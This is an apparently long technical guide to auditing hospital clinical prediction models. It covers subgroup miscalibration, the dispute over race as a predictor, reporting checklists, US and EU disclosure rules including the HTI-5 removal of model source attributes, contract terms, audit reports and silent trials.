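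Missing data can make a model appear to fit a subgroup poorly. If staff order fewer blood tests for one group and the developers fill the gaps with the median, the model will give that group's sickest patients risks that are too close to average. The auditor can delete the same share of tests from another group's records and rerun the model. If performance falls to a similar level, missing tests are a likely cause of the difference.

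The model's sensitivity was 40% in patients who needed an interpreter and 58% in the rest. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the interval for the gap excluded zero. Case mix alone is also unlikely, because a model that correctly assigned lower risks to a healthier group would still predict the right number of deaths, and this one predicted 35 deaths among patients who needed an interpreter when there were 50. With 50 deaths, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9. The auditor would next check the label and the missing data.

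If those checks found nothing, the hospital could recalibrate the model for this group. If the true risk is 1.43 times the predicted risk at every level, a predicted risk of 3.5% corresponds to a true risk of 5%. Lowering the group's threshold from 5% to 3.5% would produce the same alerts as recalibrating and keeping the 5% threshold. Recalibration is usually better because clinicians who read the score will also see the right risk. With only 50 deaths, the correction would be imprecise, so the hospital should test it on later patients.

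When no remedy works, the hospital can restrict the model to groups in which its net benefit is positive. This avoids harmful alerts but gives the other patients no benefit, so they may need another form of review.

### Evidence on recalibration, thresholds and forced equality

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues compared these remedies in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), using US insurance claims to train models that predict heart attacks and strokes within ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins. The team trained models in the ordinary way on everyone, trained separate models for each group, and tried methods that penalise differences between groups or concentrate on the group with the worst performance.

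No method consistently beat ordinary training on net benefit. A few improved it slightly for some groups, but only because they produced better-calibrated models. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

They also trained models with a penalty for unequal error rates. As the penalty grew, the error rates converged, but the AUROC fell in every racial and ethnic group. A small penalty did little harm and improved calibration, while a large one reduced net benefit in every group, mainly because it made the models miscalibrated. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the error rates differed again.

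These results assume that the labels are equally accurate in every group and that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied a case where capacity is limited, using a model that selects people for lung cancer scans. With scans for only 3% of people, they compared the most efficient ways of setting separate thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Across these options, the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000 people, while the overall benefit varied by only 0.8. A hospital could therefore favour deprived patients without reducing the overall benefit much, but it would have to justify scanning some of them ahead of others at higher risk.

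### The dispute over race as a predictor

Under outcome, label or presentation shift, a model may need to know a patient's group to be calibrated. Many clinicians object to this when the groups are racial. *Bias in medical AI* argues that race is a social construct and an unreliable proxy for genetic differences, and that racial differences in health may only stand in for deprivation. Finding out a patient's race can also be a practical problem. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to guess it or ask the patient to complete a heart risk calculation.

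Leaving race out also has disadvantages. In UK Biobank, the diabetes model's benefit to Asian people was 55 per 10,000 with ethnicity as a predictor and about 23 without it. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that without race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss diabetes screening that should benefit them, while about 9% of white patients would get screening whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, removing race would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about 3 percentage points. PREVENT, the American Heart Association's race-free equations, can include a deprivation index based on postcode, but a neighbourhood average can be wrong for an individual.

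Miscalibration sometimes changes few decisions. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without race for three diseases.

| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who get the same recommendation | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 | 388 | 11 | 158 |
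| Added net benefit from race, per 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

The gains are small because race changes the recommendation only for people near the threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment are almost equal. The gains are larger when treatment is scarce. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could get statins, the gain from including race would be about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients. Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were accurate and derived the models without race by averaging over race, so models retrained without race might do better than the ones they derived.

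Including race can also make a model worse for the groups it is meant to help. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found that adding race lowered sensitivity for Black and Hispanic emergency patients. A likely reason is that the label was a decision by staff. If doctors admitted fewer Black patients who were equally ill, a model given race as an input can learn to repeat that pattern. An auditor should therefore be more willing to accept race as an input when the model predicts a laboratory result or death than when it predicts admission, referral or cost.

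Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, examined a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. The developers had replaced race with the child's history of infection and how long the fever had lasted. Among the 112 Black children, the new version recommended a catheter for 27 for whom the old version had not, and withdrew the recommendation for 7. Among the 180 other children, it added 8 recommendations and withdrew 35.

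The change narrowed the gap in sensitivity but barely changed the average expected outcome, measured from treatment costs. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the gap in expected outcomes between Black and other children did not improve significantly either. That conclusion is doubtful because the reported p-value of 0.44 does not fit the other reported figures. The gap fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068, and the reduction of 0.0083 was about three times its reported standard deviation of 0.0027.

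### Whether a multistage workflow helped

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (2026), tested a combination of remedies for bias on models that predict readmission within 30 days. They compared an ordinary random forest with a version that also used indicators of missing data and weighted patients to correct the racial mix of the training set. They tested both versions on 20,203 hospital stays of people with diabetes and trained a separate pair on synthetic Medicare claims.

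| | Diabetes, ordinary | Diabetes, with remedies | Medicare, ordinary | Medicare, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.183 |
| Largest gap in the share flagged | 0.206 | 0.124 | 0.693 | 0.730 |
| Lowest sensitivity ÷ highest | 0.444 | 0.291 | 0.656 | 0.625 |

On the diabetes data, the remedies brought the shares of patients flagged in each racial group closer together, but the sensitivities appeared to move further apart. The intervals for the sensitivity ratio overlap widely (0.22–0.69 and 0.10–0.55), so chance could explain that change. On the Medicare data, neither measure improved. The study calls the last row an "equalized odds ratio", but that row compares only sensitivities, not false-positive rates.

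The more basic problem is that both models' predicted risks were far from the observed rates. About 11% of the diabetes patients were readmitted, so giving everyone a risk of 11% would produce a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, 1 or 0) of 0.099. Both models scored more than twice that. The model with the remedies was also miscalibrated within racial groups. Correcting the predicted risks would have been a better first step than reweighting the training data.

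The planned workflow also included steps for changes over time and for predictors that stand in for race, but Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An did not run them. They added the missing-data indicators and the weights at the same time, so the results cannot show what either did alone. They also applied the remedies without first establishing what had caused the gaps.

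## What guidelines and law ask developers and hospitals to disclose

Auditors often cannot explain a performance gap between groups, or establish when a predictor was recorded, without facts that only the developer has. Guidelines recommend that developers publish many of these facts, but following the guidelines is voluntary. Laws are harder to ignore but cover fewer of the facts. On 28 December 2026, the US will drop its most detailed requirement, which makes vendors of federally certified health record software describe how they built and tested their prediction tools.

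### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model. PROBAST+AI (2025) gives people who judge such studies 16 questions about how the model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. Many medical journals ask authors for a completed TRIPOD checklist, but neither document is law, and a vendor that doesn't publish studies has little reason to use either.

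| Area | What authors should report (TRIPOD+AI) | What reviewers judge (PROBAST+AI) | A fault that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Data source, dates, setting, eligibility rules and the flow of patients | Whether the source and the exclusions were appropriate | A query that drops patients by mistake |
| Predictors | How and when each was measured | Whether each would be available when the model is used | A result with an early sample time and a late storage time |
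| Outcome | Its definition, its time horizon, and how and when it was assessed | Whether the definition was sound, the same for everyone and independent of the predictors | Real cases that the label misses |
| Analysis | How the data were divided, how gaps were filled, and performance with intervals, including in key subgroups | Whether there were enough outcomes, and whether the methods allowed for overfitting | A patient with two identifiers who is in both the training and test data |

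A paper that follows the checklist would reveal many of the cohort faults that an auditor looks for. For example, its eligibility rules would show if it excluded everyone who died within 30 days. Late predictors are harder to spot because the checklist covers when a predictor was measured, not when its result became available. A blood culture taken at hour 2 may not have a result until hour 45, so a paper that reports "blood cultures from the first 24 hours" complies even if its model used results that nobody on the ward had seen by then.

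The PROBAST+AI question about availability comes closer to the storage-time rule, but reviewers have to answer it from the published paper. A reviewer who knows that coders finalise diagnoses after discharge would mark down a mortality model that uses them, but one who doesn't might accept "diagnoses from the current admission" as available. Neither document requires anyone to test for leakage, whether by deleting the late entries and rerunning the model or by shuffling the labels. Peer reviewers accepted the MIMIC studies in which Ramadan and colleagues found same-admission codes, and they might have done so even with a checklist.

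The checklist also lets authors choose the subgroups and sets no minimum number of outcomes for them. A paper that gives only the AUROC for men and for women has reported subgroup performance, but that would not show whether an alert misses more deaths among patients who need an interpreter.

TRIPOD+AI is still useful to a hospital buying a model. The auditor can ask the vendor to complete the checklist for the vendor's internal evaluation, published or not, and then ask about every item left blank.

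### Guidance for hospitals

Hospitals can choose from many other frameworks, but López Medina and colleagues found in their review that few include a test that fits a hospital's own plans.

The guidance most likely to influence US hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. Their voluntary guidance, issued in September 2025, has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. A hospital that follows it will have a committee and a process that could find label leakage or a gap in subgroup performance, but the guidance doesn't prescribe tests for either.

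CHAI also publishes a model card, a short standard description of a model that vendors fill in voluntarily. By 2025, 36 health systems were using it, according to the California Department of Justice (2026).

### The 31 source attributes

For a short time, US vendors had to fill in something similar. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. Participation is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified products, so the programme's conditions affect most hospitals.

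ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule's section on decision support as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 "source attributes" for every predictive tool they supplied with certified software. They also had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks.

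| What vendors had to describe | What an auditor could find with it |
|---|---|
| Intended use, patients and users | The hospital plans a use that the developer never intended |
| Rules for including patients in the training data, and who those patients were | Some of the hospital's patients are missing from the training data |
| Whether inputs include race, sex, age and similar characteristics | The hospital has to check the tool for discrimination |
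| Validity and fairness in test data, and in outside data where available | Nobody has tested the model elsewhere, or groups differ widely |
| Plans for monitoring and updates | Nobody has rechecked an old model |

None of the 31 entries covered when each predictor was stored or the exact rule behind the outcome label, so a vendor could have completed them all for a model that used billing codes recorded after discharge. The requirement also didn't apply to models that hospitals built themselves or bought from companies without certified software, and both kinds are common.

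### Why ONC removed them

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says the rule would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would "fully remove" what ONC calls the AI model card. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removed 14 criteria and revised seven. ONC dropped many of its planned cuts but still removed the model card.

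ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that start on 1 January 2027. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress, confirms these dates in *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, says the source attributes and the duty to manage risks both end on 28 December. Vendors will also no longer have to review and update this information regularly to stay certified, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

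ONC gave four reasons in its proposal to remove the requirement, and the California Department of Justice quotes and disputes them. ONC said that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the attributes, and that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. It also said that the expected savings and benefits had not appeared, that technology companies outside the certification programme did not have to meet the same requirement, and that removing it would encourage innovation.

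According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule's reasons were similar: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule itself, also argues that lighter certification will bring in new vendors and give hospitals more choice. The health department expects the rule's changes together to save $1.55 billion, with the model cards accounting for only part of that.

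The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) supported removing the source attributes. The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health record vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) objected that bedside clinicians were never the main readers. Health system committees use the cards to decide which tools to buy and how staff should use them. The old regulation, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), fits that account because it let only "a limited set of identified users" configure these tools. The American Hospital Association (2026) reported that its members used the information when choosing and installing tools, and called the requirement one of the few transparency standards of its kind.

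AMIA also thought it was too early to judge the requirement. Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to comply, and ONC published its proposal on 29 December 2025, so the requirement had been in force for less than a year. AMIA asked how ONC had searched for evidence of a benefit. Without a description of that search, ONC's failure to find any is only weak evidence that the requirement has no benefit.

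The evidence in favor of model cards is also thin. The California Department of Justice cites a CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 72% of physicians said they would find validation data useful. These surveys show that people want this information, but not that a card ever led a hospital to reject or correct a bad model.

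In August 2022, before the cards existed, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial algorithms. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and said that important details were proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Removing race does not guarantee an unbiased algorithm, as the one that predicted costs had shown.

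### The federal nondiscrimination rule

One of the two safeguards that ONC pointed to is a regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under the regulation, hospitals must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through any "patient care decision support tool", from a paper flowchart to a neural network. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

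A hospital that checks only model inputs would find a readmission model that uses race, but it would miss a model that uses none of these characteristics and still works less well for one group, for example because staff order fewer blood tests for patients in that group. The ban on discrimination still applies to that model, but the hospital would learn of the problem only by measuring performance in each group. The rule doesn't prescribe that measurement or require hospitals to publish the results.

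The California Department of Justice argues that hospitals will find it much harder to comply without model cards, because the cards listed the relevant inputs. A hospital can't check whether a vendor's model uses race or age if the vendor won't name the predictors. When the health department issued the regulation, it said it might consider what information the developer had supplied in judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable. A hospital that asks for the list of predictors in writing and keeps the reply will therefore be in a better position than one that never asked.

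### When the FDA reviews a model

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since 2016, US law has exempted decision support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
3. It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
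4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Many prediction models can't easily meet condition 4. A nurse who sees "sepsis risk 62%" can't check the basis for that number if it comes from hundreds of decision trees. Condition 3 causes disputes because it doesn't specify whether a risk score is a recommendation. In 2022, the FDA advised that software giving the risk of a specific disease did not meet condition 3 and was a device. The FDA issued new guidance in 2026, and AMIA says it narrows the agency's oversight under this condition.

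Two sepsis models on the same ward may therefore have different legal status. The FDA has cleared at least one sepsis tool as a device, but according to Nonalgorithmic, many tools built into medical record software fall outside FDA review, so the nondiscrimination rule is their only federal safeguard.

For a cleared device, the FDA usually publishes a summary with the intended use and some test results. An auditor can check whether the hospital's planned use matches the use the FDA reviewed. The summary can't show how well the model works on the hospital's own patients, and it seldom has enough detail to determine when a predictor's value was stored. For a tool without clearance, the hospital should ask the vendor to explain in writing why it considers the tool exempt.

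### The EU AI Act

European law requires more disclosure, but most of it goes to regulators. The EU's medical device rules usually require an independent body to approve software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and software that needs this approval counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as 2 August 2028, so hospitals signing contracts should check which date applies.

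Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must keep track of where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned them. They must look for gaps and possible biases, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on and the places where it will run. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developers of the algorithm that chose patients for extra care would have had to write down that they were using future cost as a measure of health need, and a reviewer could then have questioned that assumption.

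An auditor could find most cohort and label faults from these records. They could also find late predictors if the developer had noted storage times, which the article does not mention. But the detailed technical file is for regulators and approval bodies. The hospital receives instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.

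Hospitals must monitor the system, ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for an audit. The protocol for the 24-hour mortality model tests 12 months of admissions, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost half of the original scores.

### What hospitals should put in the contract

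US hospitals will soon have to negotiate for the information that HTI-1 required vendors to provide. Before 28 December, they can save the model cards for every tool they already use. They can still reasonably ask for cards after that date because, as AMIA points out, vendors have already done the work of meeting the requirement and now only have to keep the cards up to date.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that contracts require disclosure of the 31 attributes at purchase and again with every update. The other terms below cover audit checks that could not be done with the attributes alone.

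| Contract term | What it helps the auditor find |
|---|---|
| All 31 attributes, at purchase and with every update | Untested uses, missing groups and a lack of outside validation |
| Each predictor's source and storage time, in the development data and in live use | Late predictors |
| The exact rule for the outcome label, including the time of onset | Labels that stand in for something else or depend on clinicians' orders |
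| A list of inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability | Tools that the hospital must examine under the nondiscrimination rule |
| The number of patients and outcomes behind every subgroup result | Claims of equal performance that rest on a handful of cases |
| The hospital's right to store every score with its time and model version | Poor local performance, and any change after an update |
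| Notice and new test results before each update | A new version that works worse for some patients |
| The right to share audit results with other hospitals and regulators | Faults that another hospital has already found |

The contract should also let the hospital switch the model off without penalty if it fails the agreed local test. Otherwise, the hospital may have to keep paying for a tool it has found to be unsafe.

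Large health systems can insist on such terms more easily than small hospitals, which may have only one practical choice of record vendor. AMIA warns that vendors could start charging extra for features that certification used to require, and that smaller providers couldn't afford them. MGMA, an association of medical practices, told the health department that removing the requirements could leave practices with more liability and more of the work of evaluating tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Small hospitals could negotiate together, or share the cost of a reviewer to examine the vendor's documents under a confidentiality agreement.

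A vendor's disclosure may also be wrong. Its data dictionary might list the bedside ventilator as the source of a predictor when the live system reads a billing code. Bao and colleagues' provenance check was open to the same error because it relied on declared sources. The contract should therefore require the vendor to save the exact row of predictors used for each score during a silent trial, so that the auditor can compare what the model received with what the vendor declared.

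## Writing the audit report and deciding whether to deploy

The auditor has to write up the results so that a committee can decide what to do with the model and another auditor can repeat the work. Liu and colleagues want the full report to contain everything the audit collected or produced, from the datasets and the ranked list of risks to the final decision. Few committee members will read all of that, so the auditor also has to write a short version. Here is one for the 24-hour mortality model, with invented details.

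| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | An alert prompts a senior review within two hours. Excluded: allocating intensive-care beds, reducing care for patients with low scores |
| Versions | Model 1.4, query 2.0, data extracted six weeks after the test year ended |
| Cohort flow | 24,600 adult admissions; 4,500 left or died before hour 24; 100 duplicates removed; 20,000 remain |
| Outcome label | Death before discharge from the same admission (500). Results also given for death or discharge to a hospice (700) |
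| Predictors | Source, storage time and admissibility of each one |
| Split | Latest 12 months for testing; no patient in both sets |
| Results | 280 of 500 deaths flagged; 20 of 50 among patients who need an interpreter; all other measures with intervals |
| Tests not done | No chart review of transferred patients (no access); no test at a second hospital (no data) |
| Signed by | Auditor, senior ward doctor, data engineer, and the executive who can switch the model off |

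The extraction date matters because staff keep correcting and adding to records, so the same query can return different rows three months later. Without the date and the model version, nobody can tell whether a new result differs because of the model or the data.

The auditor should list the tests that were not done and give the reason for each. This list is easy to leave out, but without it readers tend to assume that a check with no reported problem was passed. If a vendor refused to supply storage times, for example, the auditor should write "not tested" beside each affected predictor in the predictor table.

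One of the people who sign the audit report needs the authority to stop the model, because when responsibility is shared, each person may wait for another to act. In Chang and colleagues' 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive models said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating them. Anyone who disagrees with the report's conclusion should be able to add their reasons to it.

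Liu and colleagues also want hospitals to tell clinicians about findings that affect care, and to report errors to regulators even when staff caught them in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard.

### One finding, written out

Suppose the first version of the model included total length of stay among its predictors.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | The predictor is the time from admission to discharge, which nobody knows at hour 24 |
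| Evidence | The data dictionary gives discharge time as a source. All 20,000 test rows contain a stay longer than 24 hours, which is impossible for a value known at hour 24 |
| Effect | Retraining without it lowers sensitivity from 72% to 56% and net benefit from 0.015 to 0.010 |
| Severity | Fatal |
| Remedy | Remove the predictor and anything calculated from it, such as blood tests per day of stay, then retrain and recalibrate |
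| Retest | Repeat the timing check on every predictor, then test the new version on patients admitted after the developers stopped changing it |

The auditor attaches the full comparison, made on the same test patients.

| | With total length of stay | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Patients flagged | 1,500 | 1,820 |
| Deaths flagged | 360 of 500 | 280 of 500 |
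| Positive predictive value | 24% | 15% |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The retrained model may still be worth using, but a committee that saw only the first column would expect it to flag 80 more deaths a year than it can. The unrepaired model could do even worse than the figures in the second column. At hour 24 the live field would be empty or would show one day for everyone. In training, only patients who left or died soon after their first day had a value of one day.

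The retest needs new patients because the developers have now seen the results for the old ones.

### Severity grades

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | The results do not describe the model that would run on the ward, or the planned use would probably harm patients | A predictor stored after hour 24 | No use, and no silent trial, until a retest |
| Major | The results are sound, but the model fails a pass criterion or serves one group badly | 50 deaths where the model predicted 35, among patients who need an interpreter | Repair or restriction before clinicians see scores |
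| Minor | The fault is unlikely to change a decision about a patient | A missing unit in the data dictionary | Correction by an agreed date |

Suppose a committee gives one point for each of ten checks and sets the pass mark at eight. The model with length of stay fails one check and passes with nine points. But the calibration, subgroup and net benefit figures all came from a model whose inputs included each patient's full length of stay, which isn't known until discharge, so they don't show how the model would perform on the ward. After fixing the leak, the auditor has to repeat those checks.

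Bao and colleagues use the same three grades and give a separate verdict for fatal faults. In their tests on simulated records, a model with late predictors passed the net benefit check, although its AUPRC fell from 0.45 to 0.27 without them. They grade a failure on net benefit as minor. Hospitals should not copy this, because alerts with a net benefit below zero do more harm than good.

The risk priority number used to plan the audit can't replace these grades, because it can score very different faults the same. In the hip-fracture audit, a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 1 meant at most once in six months. Multiplying them gives 4, the same score as a harmless fault that occurs several times a day.

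A strict rule can also delay a good model because of a trivial fault. If three of 16,000 training patients also appear in the test set, the auditor can rescore the model without them and lower the fault's grade if nothing changes. A late predictor should still be graded fatal even when its measured effect is small, because its value will be wrong or missing in live use and it is usually easy to remove.

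### Choosing a verdict

| Verdict | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Nobody can repair the fault, or the repaired model does no better than the ward's existing warning score | Patients lose a tool that better data might have saved |
| Repair and retest | The cause is known and the developer can fix it | Developers adjust the model until it passes the same test |
| Deploy for a restricted group | The model works except in patients whom staff can identify before it produces a score | The excluded patients get worse care |
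| Proceed to a silent trial | No fatal fault remains and the model meets the criteria on past records | Staff treat the trial as approval |

Liu and colleagues warn that restricting a model can legitimise a two-tier health system. In the running example, the alert has a positive net benefit (0.007) among patients who need an interpreter, so recalibrating the model is better than excluding them, which would take away useful alerts.

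The audit decision for the first version of the 24-hour model is therefore "repair and retest". If the second version passes when tested on new patients, it can go to a silent trial, but the hospital must resolve the calibration problem before clinicians see any scores. Even a restricted deployment should start with a silent trial, because the hospital cannot tell from past records whether the live system will exclude the right people.

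### Comparing live inputs with the later record

The model must stay unchanged during a silent trial, or nobody can tell which version produced the results. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running such trials in pathology, states that they can test whether the system finds eligible patients in real time, can get their data, runs the model reliably and delivers predictions in time to act on.

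The hospital saves the predictor values used for every live score. Later it extracts data for the same patients and days from the database that researchers use, and compares the two. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison at the University of Michigan for a model that predicts infection with *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that patients can catch in hospital.

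| | Past records, 2019–20 | Live data, 2020–21 | Later extract of the live period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.767 | 0.783 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

The live data and the later extract cover the same 26,864 admissions, so the difference of 0.016 in AUROC between them comes from how the hospital collected the data. Comparing the later extract with the previous year shows the effect of time. The AUROC rose by 0.005, while the Brier score worsened by 0.023. The evidence on AUROC is weak because only 188 patients had the infection, and the interval for the overall change runs from a fall of 0.056 to a rise of 0.033.

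The comparison of individual predictors is more useful to an auditor. Of 8,070 yes-or-no predictors, 77% differed between the two sources at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live values at a time with the later ones. Replacing medication history had the largest effect, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the trial. Even a patient's recorded history could change after admission, because entries took between a day and a week to reach the research database and the codes used to identify earlier inpatient stays could change.

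The trial also exposed faults that were not visible in past records. The model failed to run on 10 of 356 days. The team had to identify patients from the hospital's live census, because the codes that defined the cohort in past records could change during a stay.

### How much performance drops in live use

A recent British trial shows how past records can mislead a committee about both the model and the practice it would replace. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that predicted which patients would need intensive care after planned surgery at a London hospital group. The larger model used booking and pre-surgery assessment forms, and the smaller one mainly used routine measurements and details of the operation. Both ran silently for three weeks.

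| | Past records | Live, one day before surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5,799 | 710 |
| Patients admitted to intensive care | 16.5% | 11.4% |
| AUROC, larger model | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| AUROC, smaller model | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Average precision, larger model | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Average precision, smaller model | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Intensive-care patients with a bed already booked | 80% | 61% |

Average precision is a way of calculating AUPRC, so part of its fall reflects the lower admission rate. The larger model's problem probably arose mainly because the forms were 85–95% complete in past records but only 45–55% complete live. The trial had only 81 intensive-care admissions, so chance could explain the smaller model's higher average precision. But the smaller model also forecast the daily number of beds more accurately at all three sites, whereas the larger model had done at least as well on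 past records.

Past records also made the existing booking system look better than it was. In those records, bookings appeared to forecast demand better than either model at every site, but in the live trial both models beat the bookings at two of the three sites. A committee that had seen only the past records would have had good reason to reject both models.

Other silent trials found smaller drops or none. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a genetic test for blood cancers would find a mutation, and measured an AUROC of 0.77 live and 0.76 on past records. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a children's hospital ran a length-of-stay model for six months and got results consistent with its earlier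 test. In *From prediction to practice*, the AUROC of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over 13 months. Teams that publish live trials have probably taken unusual care to match live fields to historical ones, so a hospital that installs a model with less preparation may see a larger drop.

The children's intensive-care model in *P-WIN deployment* detected 73% of deteriorations during a 90-day silent run in 2026, compared with 80% on past records. The interval for the live figure (64% to 81%) includes 80%. The silent run also allowed a comparison with current practice. The unit's rule-based tool detected 39% of the same events and staff meetings detected 23%, although the meetings used a broader definition of risk. The events the model missed occurred a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it detected.

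### How long a silent trial should last

Checking the inputs takes less time than measuring performance. The hospital in the running example admits about 770 eligible patients in two weeks, enough to notice a predictor that is missing for one patient in 20. But only about 19 of those patients would die, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. If the model's true sensitivity is 56%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points after one month, 9 after three months and 6 after six.

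Three months is a reasonable minimum for this trial. The hospital can check the inputs after two weeks and restart the trial if it has to change the model. A longer trial gives more precise results and covers more seasons, but if the alert works, patients go without it for longer. Even a full year would include only about 50 deaths among patients who need an interpreter.

The trial also shows when alerts would arrive. Wong and colleagues found that alerts from the second Epic sepsis model clustered just after admission, when a doctor has often just seen the patient. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. A silent trial cannot show whether alerts help patients, which Yang and colleagues say requires a separate comparative study.

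### How many hospitals test their models

Chang and colleagues surveyed hospitals about whether they had tested their predictive models on their own data. Most hospitals with predictive models had tested at least some of them this way, but fewer had tested all or most of them, and that share varied widely.

| Hospitals that tested all or most models, 2024 | For accuracy | For bias |
|---|---|---|
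| All | 71% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Using the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Using another vendor | 52% | 45% |

Across all hospitals, both figures rose from their 2023 levels of 63% and 44%, but they barely rose at independent hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports 61% and 44% for local testing, close to the 2023 figures for all or most models, with lower rates at rural hospitals and in deprived areas.

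The survey did not ask why hospitals left models untested. Among respondents, 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias testing. Another 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% who said they had tested none. Some of the "don't know" answers may come from hospitals whose vendor or parent organisation does the testing, but a hospital can't act on the results if it doesn't know whether the testing was done.

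Staff time is a likely obstacle. The Stanford audit took 115 person-hours, and 20 audits of that size would take 2,300 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a year. Liu and colleagues add that an audit requires computing, data and clinical skills that standard medical courses do not teach together. These demands would help explain the gap between independent hospitals and large systems, which can spread the cost of a specialist over many sites.

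### What should trigger a new audit

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that many recommend monitoring but few specify how often to check a model or what result should prompt action. The hospital therefore has to set its own triggers before deployment.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version, retraining or a new threshold | Every check the change could affect, then a short silent trial |
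| A change to the record system | The comparison of live and extracted inputs, and the predictor timing table |
| A change to the test or codes that define the outcome | The label check and all performance measures |
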